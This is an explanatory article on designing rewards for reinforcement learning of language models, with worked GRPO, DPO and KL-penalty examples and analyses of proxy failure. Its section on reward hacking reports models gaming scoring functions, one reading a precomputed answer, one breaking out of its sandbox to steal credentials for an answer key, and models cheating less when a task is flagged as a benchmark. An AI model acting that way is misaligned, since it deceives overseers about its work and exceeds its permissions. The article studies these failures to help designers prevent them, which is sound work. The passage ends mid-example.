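# Designing rewards for relevance and factual accuracy when training language models by reinforcement learning

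## How a reward changes what a language model writes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each one, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more common. When the system is a language model, each attempt is a piece of text. Developers use reinforcement learning after a model's main training to make its answers more helpful, more accurate or better suited to some task. They have to supply the scoring procedure, called the reward function. Writing one is hard when the text should stay on its subject, answer the question and be true, because no program can measure any of these properties directly.

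A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model is called the "policy", meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer.

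In each round of training, software picks a prompt from a dataset, the model writes one or more answers, and the reward function gives each answer a single score. An optimisation algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, to make higher-scoring answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. Nathan Lambert's RLHF Book stresses that the reward usually covers the complete answer. If one sentence in ten is false, the algorithm receives a lower score but no indication of which sentence lowered it.

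### Where the number comes from

Suppose the prompt is "In what year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" A program can look for "1911" in the answer and return a reward of 1 or 0. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the usual form of this rule, which returns 1 if the answer is equivalent to a known reference answer and 0 otherwise. Such rules are consistent and take little compute, but they need a question with a known, checkable answer. A crude rule that only searches for the digits would also give "nineteen eleven" a 0.

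No reference string exists for a request to explain a pacemaker to a patient. Here developers can show people two answers, perhaps one about "electrical stimulation of the myocardium" and one about "small pulses that keep the heart beating steadily", and record which they prefer. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the common choice of formula, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b is

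1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Only the gap between the two scores is meaningful. A gap of one point means a 73% chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring response, and a gap of two points means an 88% chance. If raters tend to miss a kind of error, the reward model isn't trained to penalise it.

An LLM judge is a language model that receives grading instructions, for example "Rate this explanation of a pacemaker from 0 to 10 for accuracy and clarity", and replies with a score. It takes very little work to set up, but it can be very poor at judging factual accuracy. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tried a 0–10 judge as one of several rewards. In one example they examined closely, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. Developers also build hybrids, such as a judge with an expert's checklist or a reward model for one specialist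 field.

*Neural Language Generation* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2020) describes two ways of evaluating machine translation: human ratings and automatic comparison with human-written reference texts. From the mid-2010s, researchers also used such comparisons as rewards, with metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE that count the word sequences an output shares with a reference. A summary that has "rose" where the reference has "fell" can still score well on these metrics. *Survey on reinforcement learning for language processing* (Uc-Cetina, Navarro-Guerrero et al., 2022) described deep reinforcement learning for language as still in its infancy compared with supervised learning.

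The RLHF Book traces training with human feedback back to a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of agents playing Atari games. Researchers first applied the method to language models in 2019, and OpenAI used it for InstructGPT in 2022 and then for ChatGPT. In late 2024, the paper on Tülu 3, an open model, introduced the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on tasks whose answers can be checked, and DeepSeek R1 made the method famous soon afterwards.

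### The objective

Whatever the source of the reward, most of these methods start from the same objective. Training searches for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt from the training set, y is an answer the policy writes to it, r(x, y) is the reward, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The reference model, π₀, is usually a frozen copy of the model from before this training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. For each prompt, it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over answers the policy writes. It is zero when both models give every answer the same probability. If every answer the policy still writes has become twice as likely as before, it is log 2, about 0.69.

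The weight β converts that distance into units of reward. A divergence of 0.69 lowers the reward by about 0.03 at β = 0.04 and by about 0.35 at β = 0.5. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety among the answers. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that without the penalty, a policy that always repeats one correct answer scores 1 on a pass/fail reward, the same as a policy that keeps the full range of correct answers.

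### One step of GRPO by hand

The objective doesn't specify how to change the parameters. Early work with human feedback mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains a separate "value model" to estimate how much reward to expect. An algorithm needs a baseline like this to tell a good answer from an ordinary one. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model, often as large as the policy, and instead uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question, but four are enough to show the arithmetic.

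Let the reward for the Curie question be 1 for a correct year, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an answer that gives no year.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "1911" | 1 | +1.41 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "She won it for chemistry" | 0 | 0 |
| "1903" | −1 | −1.41 |

The mean reward is (1 + 0 + 0 − 1) / 4 = 0, and the standard deviation is √((1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4) = 0.707. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. GRPO assigns that advantage to every token of the answer, then raises the probabilities of the tokens in "1911" and lowers those of the tokens in "1903". It also limits how much the update can gain from changing any one token's probability, which keeps the step small. The KL penalty is a separate term.

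An answer's advantage depends on the rewards of the other answers in its group. An "I don't know" with a reward of 0 has an advantage of −1.73 in a group with three correct answers and +1.73 in a group with three wrong ones. Harsher penalties also have less effect than their size suggests. If the wrong year in the table received −10 instead of −1, its advantage would move only from −1.41 to −1.72, while the two answers without a year would rise from 0 to +0.50. Multiplying all the rewards by ten would not change any advantage. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that when a group has only two answers, the better one always has an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, however far apart their rewards are.

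When all the answers in a group receive the same reward, the policy can't learn from those rewards which answer is better. Every deviation from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation; Vojnovic and Yun define the resulting 0/0 as zero. Whether four answers are all correct or all wrong, only the KL penalty then affects the policy. This wastes more computation as training proceeds, because the policy answers more and more prompts correctly every time. *DAPO* (2025), which modifies GRPO, discards prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. With this change, its training runs reached the same performance sooner.

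An earlier version of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that when a group is nearly unanimous, dividing by its small standard deviation inflates the advantages. In a group of eight answers graded pass/fail, a lone correct answer gets an advantage of +2.65, whereas each of four correct answers gets +1. A lone answer marked correct by mistake gets the same large weight.

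### The ideal end point

For the objective above there is an exact solution. The best possible policy, written π⁺ here, is

π⁺(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Each answer's new probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and divided by the total Z(x), so that the probabilities again sum to one. Dymetman's short proof rewrites the objective for a given prompt as β · [log Z − KL(π ‖ π⁺)]. Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, at π = π⁺. The formula is much older than language models. Physicists call it the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

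Suppose the four answers to the Curie question were the only possible ones, and the starting model gave the wrong year half the time.

| Answer (reward) | Start | β = 10 | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1911" (1) | 10% | 11.5% | 31.8% | 93.0% |
| "I don't know" (0) | 20% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 3.4% |
| "She won it for chemistry" (0) | 20% | 20.8% | 23.4% | 3.4% |
| "1903" (−1) | 50% | 47.0% | 21.5% | 0.2% |

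A large β leaves the model almost as it was, and a small β moves nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring answer. The two answers with equal rewards keep their original ratio at every β, so a designer who prefers an honest "I don't know" to a true remark that misses the question must give them different rewards. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero, because the reward only changes probabilities by multiplying them.

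The right β depends on the starting model. For pass/fail rewards, Dymetman calculates that 90% of answers would pass at a β of 0.23 if the starting model passes 10% of the time, and at 0.45 if it passes half the time. A β copied from a project with a different starting model can therefore produce a different pass rate.

Real training only approximates this end point. A model's architecture may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, and then a small β can favour a few safe answers over the full range of good ones. Dymetman demonstrates this with a toy model in which nine of the 27 possible sequences pass the check. At β = 0.2 the trained model put 97% of its probability on three sequences, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. Vojnovic and Yun prove that GRPO also converges to a different distribution, because it rescales the rewards and its estimate of the KL penalty has a different gradient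 from the true penalty. The formula is best read as a guide to the direction of β's effect.

Experiments with full-size models show an effect in the same direction. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), GRPO with a small β drifted towards minimal answers, some with no reasoning, that still earned the reward. This is reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher score without the behaviour the designer wanted. Chen and colleagues rewarded answers that did not contradict retrieved web documents, and found that a β of 0.001 produced overly short, uninformative answers while 0.003 did not. The threshold is not firm, since their main run on an 8-billion-parameter model used 0.001 with good results, perhaps partly because they stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

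Some developers leave the penalty out, as *DAPO* does for mathematical reasoning. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that too large a penalty suppresses the exploration that learning requires. Dropping it seems easier to defend where a program can check the final answer than where the reward only approximates truth or relevance.

### Fresh answers or fixed pairs

GRPO is an online method: the policy keeps writing new answers during training, and the reward function grades them. Offline methods learn from a dataset that someone collected beforehand. The best known is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues derived from the ideal end point. Solving that formula for the reward gives

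r(x, y) = β · log(π⁺(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β · log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and in the difference the Z terms, which are very expensive to compute, cancel. A developer can therefore skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b, the quantity to minimise is

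−log σ( β · log(π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)) − β · log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)) ),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that turned score gaps into percentages above. Training raises a relative to b, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round.

DPO needs no sampling during training, so it is simpler and uses less compute. Rafailov and colleagues found that, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, it performed at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. However, the preference pairs stay the same while the policy changes. If training removes one kind of error and another appears, the dataset may contain no examples of the new one.

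To isolate the effect of online training, *DeepSeekMath* compares two ways of fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, one using answers from the starting model and the other using answers from the current model. The two runs performed similarly early on, but the online run was clearly better later. For factual accuracy, Chen and colleagues used the share of claims supported by evidence both to choose DPO pairs and as an online reward. The share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 53.4% with DPO and to 40.6% with online training. Online training may not account for the whole difference, because DPO used only two of the eight answers generated per prompt. Online training also optimizes a reward more strongly, which increases the effect of the reward's flaws. The online model's score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges general answer quality, fell from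 54.7 to 42.2, compared with 53.0 for DPO.

Large systems can be online to different degrees. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes training in which some answers take minutes to generate, so many come from a version of the model several updates old. Even with identical parameters, the software that generates the answers and the software that trains the model can compute slightly different probabilities. The usual correction weights each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and caps extreme ratios, but the capping introduces its own bias.

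## Turning the intended behaviour into a score

The training algorithms above work with whatever reward they are given. Its designer usually wants the model to do something like "answer the patient's question truthfully and keep to the point", but has to compute something else, such as the share of an answer's claims that a web search supports. Researchers call this substitute a proxy. A proxy can match the designer's intent on almost every answer the starting model writes and still be a bad reward, because training may favour the few answers that the proxy scores wrongly.

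Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, imagine a model that answers every question with the same Wikipedia article. If the article is long and accurate, the reply has a factual precision (supported claims divided by all claims) of 100% and a high detail level (the number of supported claims). If the article is about the heart and every prompt comes from cardiology, the reply also passes a check of domain relevance, which covers only whether a text belongs to the field. It can even pass a crude search for a reference answer if the article happens to contain the right string. But it fails a check of answer relevance, which covers whether the text addresses the question, and it would lose nearly every comparison with an ordinary reply.

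A milder version appeared in their early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

### Why proxies fail

The encyclopedia model does well because the designer left out answer relevance. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar gap in rewards built from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. Even when a strong model did the grading during training, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained model improved mostly on completeness and on criteria that require something to be present, while its factual correctness, conciseness and relevance declined. A more accurate grader can't fix this, because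 the missing qualities aren't in the rubric.

Other proxies measure something that usually accompanies the desired quality. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score length, and training then produces long answers that are no more informative. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length correction in DPO-type methods, but quality still fell as training went on, perhaps more than without the correction.

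A score can also be aimed at the right quality but measure it inaccurately. In an experiment from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained against a 72-billion-parameter judge stopped answering questions and produced generic, content-free replies. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a grader marked a criterion as met and three stronger judges all disagreed. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion, and in 35%, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state. The remaining 29% were loose matches, mostly answers that were only on the right topic.

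Finally, a score may be valid only for the kind of answer it was developed on. Suppose the longer answers really were better in all of a reward model's training examples, but no answer exceeded 300 words. Those examples provide no evidence about 2,000-word answers, but the model will still score such answers, probably highly.

### The overoptimisation curve

Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Measuring how quickly this happens to a reward model requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human ratings are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score the gold score. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy models on those labels,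 optimised a policy against each proxy, and tracked both scores. As the proxy score climbed, the gold score rose and then fell.

They described the gold score by a formula in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning it is

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back to zero at 2.72 times that distance, which is 7.4 times the KL divergence. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

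| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The decline was gentler with larger proxy models. More preference data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

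The fall in the gold score must come from proxy errors that are larger on the answers that training favours, not from random error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus bias plus noise. Gao and colleagues calculate that if the only error is independent, normally distributed noise, the real share of any gain in the proxy is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). When the two variances are equal, half the gain is real, so the gold score keeps rising at half the proxy's rate. A bias that adds the same amount to every answer wouldn't make the gold score fall either. Gao and colleagues attribute the larger errors mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

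Their experiment used a model in place of human raters, so it leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what they actually want. Other experiments have produced the same shape, though. It appeared in the 2024 experiments with DPO-type methods, which don't use a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports it for rubrics, using gold scores from a judge that cost 20 times as much as the training judge.

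### Reward hacking in recent models

To measure how a grader's errors grow during training, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the criteria it checked. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured what share of the criteria for which the model had newly earned credit were ones that three stronger judges all rejected. That share rose from 39% at the start to 65% at the end. On science questions it rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two fields and showed no upward trend. An error rate measured before training can therefore badly understate how much of the credit a model newly earns during training is wrong.

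Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, agreed. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the other model was still improving when training ended.

Commercial models have learned to exploit scoring programs too. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how OpenAI's o3 behaved on software and research tasks given to it by the evaluation group METR. In one case, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but instead it found the correct answer that the scoring system had already computed, and returned that. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one set of tasks and about 30% on another, perhaps because it could read the whole scoring function in the second set. METR also asked o3 ten times whether one of its plans to cheat matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Telling o3 not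 to cheat made almost no difference, which suggests that a clearer prompt won't make up for a faulty reward.

The effects of reward hacking can reach well beyond the training tasks. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained a large model on 80 tasks they knew to be hackable. In simulated security tests, the resulting model broke out of its restricted environment and stole credentials to obtain an answer key. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. The researchers write that the industry still lacks a general solution to reward hacking.

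The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. The security company Gray Swan tests agents in 25 scenarios, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a news report on the same test, gives rates as high as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Low rates call for some caution. In a small, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%.

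### A ranking test before training

A designer can find many faults in a reward before training a model on it. The first step is to turn the intended behaviour into requirements that two readers would usually judge the same way. For example, "be helpful about medicines" is too vague, but it could be replaced with testable requirements such as "the answer tells the patient whether to take the drug" and "no claim contradicts the evidence". Graders often credit half of a compound criterion, so each requirement should contain only one condition.

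Next, the designer writes several contrasting answers to one prompt and decides how they should rank before computing any scores. Take the invented prompt "I take warfarin. Can I have ibuprofen for a headache?" and these six answers, from best to worst:

1. True and relevant: "Best avoided. It raises your risk of bleeding and can irritate the stomach. Paracetamol is usually safer, though several days of it can strengthen warfarin's effect."
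2. Padded: the first answer followed by the fifth.
3. One safe sentence: "Ibuprofen can interact with warfarin."
4. Abstention: "I don't know. Please ask a pharmacist."
5. True but off topic: "Warfarin slows clotting. It was first sold as rat poison, its name comes from a Wisconsin research foundation, and patients on it need regular blood tests."
6. Relevant but false: "Yes. Ibuprofen relieves headaches, doesn't affect bleeding, is gentle on the stomach and is safer than paracetamol."

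Another designer might rank the safe sentence above the padded answer, but any designer needs to settle the order in advance. Suppose that factual precision is the only reward and that the verifier makes no mistakes. The last column uses a variant of factual precision that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues include in a larger reward. This variant adds one to the number of claims to avoid division by zero.

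| Answer | Supported / all claims | Precision | Precision with one added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. True and relevant | 4 / 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 2. Padded | 8 / 8 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 3. One safe sentence | 1 / 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 4. Abstention | 0 / 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 5. Off topic | 4 / 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6. False | 1 / 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Precision fails the test. It gives the top score to four very different answers, including one that ignores the question. The designer has to choose a score for the abstention. If it gets 1, the model can earn full marks by never answering. If it gets 0, it ranks below the false answer, which gives dangerous advice. In a GRPO group of these six answers, the abstention's advantage would then be −1.69, against −1.09 for the false answer. With the abstention at 0, precision puts seven of the 15 possible pairs in the wanted order, ties six and reverses two.

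These ties would break in training, because a real model is more accurate on some claims than on others. If its four claims are right 99%, 95%, 85% and 80% of the time, the first alone has an expected precision of 0.99, while all four together have 0.90. The reward therefore favours the single safe sentence. The variant in the last column orders ten pairs correctly and ties only one, but it reverses four and ranks the padded answer first. Someone might adopt this variant only to avoid a division by zero, but it makes the reward favour padding instead of short answers.

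Testing a reward on one prompt can reveal a fault but can't show that the reward is sound, so the designer should repeat the test on different kinds of prompts. Some developers automate a similar check. *RARE* (2026) describes methods that derive criteria from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and discard rubrics that rank such pairs wrongly. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair faulty rubrics before training starts. *RARE* also notes that fixed criteria can stop distinguishing between answers as a model changes, which is a reason to repeat the test during training with the model's own answers.

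Handwritten answers will also miss strange replies that no person would think of, such as a lone "{", which some judges accept as correct. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which of these patterns a model will exploit first by multiplying how often the starting policy produces each pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In their main experiment, the model exploited the judge in 12 of 36 training runs, and the pattern with the highest product was exploited first in all 12. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the right pattern in six. A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how often it would be exploited, as the more accurate of two related judges was exploited more often.

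Lyu and colleagues had planted the patterns in the policy's earlier training data, because the original model almost never produced them, so the result is weak evidence of how common such failures are. But designers can easily check for them by sampling a few thousand answers from the starting model and looking for odd ones that the judge accepts. Hard prompts are the best place to look, since exploitation occurred only on them. This was probably because a wrongly accepted reply to a hard prompt is often the only one in its group to earn a reward.

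### What the usual safeguards do

The RLHF Book says that optimising a proxy requires regularisation, and a common argument is that a proxy needn't be perfect if something limits how far training can go. The usual limit is a KL penalty, which works well against some hacks and poorly against others because it measures only the distance from the starting model. Suppose the starting model already replies with one safe sentence 1% of the time. A policy that always does so has a divergence of log 100, about 4.6, so the penalty is 0.18 at β = 0.04. If a policy instead recites 500 tokens of an encyclopedia article, and the starting model typically gives each token a probability of one half, the divergence is about 347 and the penalty about 14. At β = 0.001 that penalty falls to 0.35, which a generous reward could outweigh.

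In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without it, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a rule for how much divergence to allow when the reward comes from preference data. The achievable gain grows roughly as

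√min(K, log M),

where K is the permitted divergence and M the number of comparisons behind the reward model. Once K passes about log M, which is 9.2 for 10,000 comparisons, more divergence adds risk and no benefit. More data raises the limit slowly: going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the possible gain by about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, but they selected among answers from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

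Early stopping saves the best version of the model only if someone can identify it. The training reward does not help identify it, because in all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues the reward was highest at or near the end, even when quality had peaked much earlier. They suggest measuring how likely the policy is, without seeing the rubric, to write the answers it writes when the rubric is in its prompt. This measure needs no outside judge, and it peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. Stopping early does not undo what the model has already learned, and with the weak medical grader 39% of new credits were already wrong at the first check.

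Developers can also train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. This helps when the models make different mistakes, since an answer that one model overrates may get a lower score from the others. But if all of them learned from raters who liked long answers, they will all overvalue length. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which such ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Different graders may also share weaknesses. In Mahmoud's experiments, the weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. *Rubric Dropout* varies the criteria instead. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same random part of the rubric, so a fixed template gets a high score less reliably, but it can't add criteria missing from the full rubric.

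Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers more directly addresses the problem that its scores are reliable only for ordinary text. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b · d · log k to the gold score. In the example above, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 5 from 0.98 to 4.4. This is probably optimistic, because the calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first.

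When a designer catches a model exploiting the reward, METR advises repairing the scoring function rather than adding a penalty for that behaviour, because a penalty that depends on detection also favours hacks that the detector misses. One repair is unlikely to be enough. Lyu and colleagues blocked a known loophole with a fixed rule in four training runs, and the model found another in every run.

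## Scoring relevance to a field and to a question

Suppose someone asks a medical assistant, "My father has small-cell lung cancer. Will surgery help?" An accurate passage about removing colon tumours belongs to oncology but doesn't answer the question. A useful reply might contain almost no technical vocabulary: "Probably not. This cancer has usually spread by the time doctors find it, so they treat it with drugs and radiation."

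The colon passage has high domain relevance because it belongs to the field, and the plain reply has high answer relevance because it addresses the question. A false reply can have both kinds of relevance. For example, "Yes, surgery cures most patients" is false, but it is about the right cancer and answers the question.

A scorer that isn't given the question can measure an answer's relevance to it only indirectly, for example by comparing the answer with a reference answer written for that question. Of the four common kinds of scorer, only an LLM judge is given the question. Word overlap and embedding similarity compare the answer with a reference, and a classifier is given only the answer.

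### A classifier's probability

A domain classifier is a small model that has learned from texts inside and outside the field. Its reward for an answer y is the probability it gives to the field:

r(y) = P(field | y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(y))),

where s(y) is the network's raw score. This takes one pass through a small network, so it costs far less than a large judge. But the colon passage would get a score near 1, and so would any other fluent text about cancer.

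Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Few-Shot Text Generation Adaptation*, used such a reward to train a small network to write product reviews of up to 30 words for a new category, such as office products, from five or ten examples. They warn that a generator can learn to produce unreadable text that the classifier scores highly. To counter this, they kept retraining the classifier on the generator's latest output. Even so, a generator trained on the reward alone repeated a few sentence patterns and produced few texts in the target category. Adding ordinary supervised training on the examples reduced the problem.

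They also found that repetition inflates measurements of domain relevance. If a model writes 1,000 reviews, of which 800 belong to the category and 300 of those are duplicates, its accuracy is 80% if the duplicates count as correct and 50% if they don't.

Current models rarely write unreadable text at the start of training, but GRPO can magnify trivial differences in the classifier's scores. Suppose four answers are all clearly about oncology and score 0.990, 0.992, 0.994 and 0.996. Dividing by the standard deviation gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, as large as if the scores were far apart. The policy then learns whatever makes a text look slightly more typical of oncology, which is probably more jargon. A threshold avoids this. If every answer that scores above 0.5 gets a reward of 1, these four tie and the classifier doesn't affect their advantages.

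### Words shared with a reference

The simplest comparison with a reference counts shared words. BLEU, the translation metric, is

BLEU = B · exp((log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄) / 4),

where pₙ is the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference. B penalises short answers. It is 1 if the answer is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the answer. An answer half as long as its reference therefore loses 63% of its score.

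In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that BLEU, despite its poor reputation for open-ended text, agreed with people's choices between two chatbot answers 74.2% of the time with five references per prompt. A reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 76.7%, and always choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute than the reward model. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with BLEU as the reward, its average score on four instruction-following tests rose from 34.3 to 44.6, compared with 45.9 when they used the reward model.

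In *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) got much worse results from ROUGE-L, which scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They also tried BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words, and their own PrefBERT, a small model that reads the reference and the answer together and predicts a quality rating. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least 4 out of 5.

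| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 3-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.9% | 53.2% |
| ROUGE-L | 8.8% | 40.7% |
| BERTScore | 6.5% | 47.9% |
| PrefBERT | 65.4% | 70.7% |

The references probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Many of those in the second study came from Reddit or from an older OpenAI model, and supervised training on them also cut the share of good answers to about 14% for both models. The references were apparently worse than what the models already wrote, so moving closer to them made the answers worse. Chang and colleagues mostly started from models without instruction training, which had more to learn from a reference. They also found that using references from a very weak model lowered BLEU's agreement with people to 60.9%, less than the agreement achieved by choosing the longer answer. A designer should therefore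 check that the references are better than the starting model's own answers before rewarding any similarity to them.

### Concepts shared with a reference

Word overlap gives no credit for "heart attack" when the reference has "myocardial infarction". An ontology, a maintained catalogue of a field's concepts, can fix this. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) gives both phrases the same identifier and gives heparin and warfarin different ones. A program called an entity linker finds the identifiers in each text. If the answer contains g concepts, the reference contains n, and they share m, the score is

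F1 = 2m / (g + n).

F1 balances precision, m/g, against recall, m/n.

Tanna and Jindal (2026), in *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, put this score into a reward for clinical questions:

R = 0.6 · judge + 0.3 · concept F1 + 0.1 · consistency.

The consistency term lowers the reward for padding and repetition. The judge is a small language model that grades answers on clinical accuracy, terminology, evidence and safety, giving a probability to each grade from 0 to 5. The reward uses 1 − H/log₂ 6, where H is the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. The formula as written measures only certainty, although the stated aim is to favour high grades. An answer given a grade of 0 with probability 1 therefore gets a reward of 1, higher than the 0.61 for an answer with the probability split evenly between 4 and 5.

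They trained models with GRPO on MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, but had the models write out answers instead of choosing a letter. They used 500 test questions to compare the result with supervised training. "Exact match" requires the same wording as the reference answer, and "token F1" measures word overlap with it.

| Model | Training | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
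| Phi-3-mini, 3.8 billion parameters | Supervised | 0.680 | 0.145 |
| | Composite reward | 0.700 | 0.202 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion parameters | Supervised | 0.570 | 0.124 |
| | Composite reward | 0.650 | 0.168 |

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research used for both training and testing, token F1 was 22% higher than with supervised training for Phi-3-mini and 17% higher for Llama. These gains are weaker evidence than they look, because token F1 measures overlap with the reference, which part of the training reward also encourages. Phi-3-mini's gain in exact match was not statistically significant. Llama's was larger, but DPO with randomly chosen wrong options reached an exact match of 0.640 without any ontology.

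The concept score did badly without the judge. When the reward combined it with only the consistency term, Phi-3-mini's exact match was 0.592, compared with 0.560 before training and 0.680 after supervised training. With the judge but not the concept score, exact match was 0.667. The full reward scored about three points higher than that, but this difference was also not significant.

When Tanna and Jindal applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed between steps 250 and 500 at every setting they tried. They blame the way the KL penalty enters the training loss when each batch holds one example, although the smaller models trained without collapsing at the same settings. With supervised training, the 7B model reached an exact match of 0.775, higher than any model they trained with the new reward.

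Concept overlap also ignores how an answer connects its concepts. Consider this invented pair:

- Reference: "Metformin is contraindicated in severe kidney failure."
- Answer: "Metformin is indicated in severe kidney failure."

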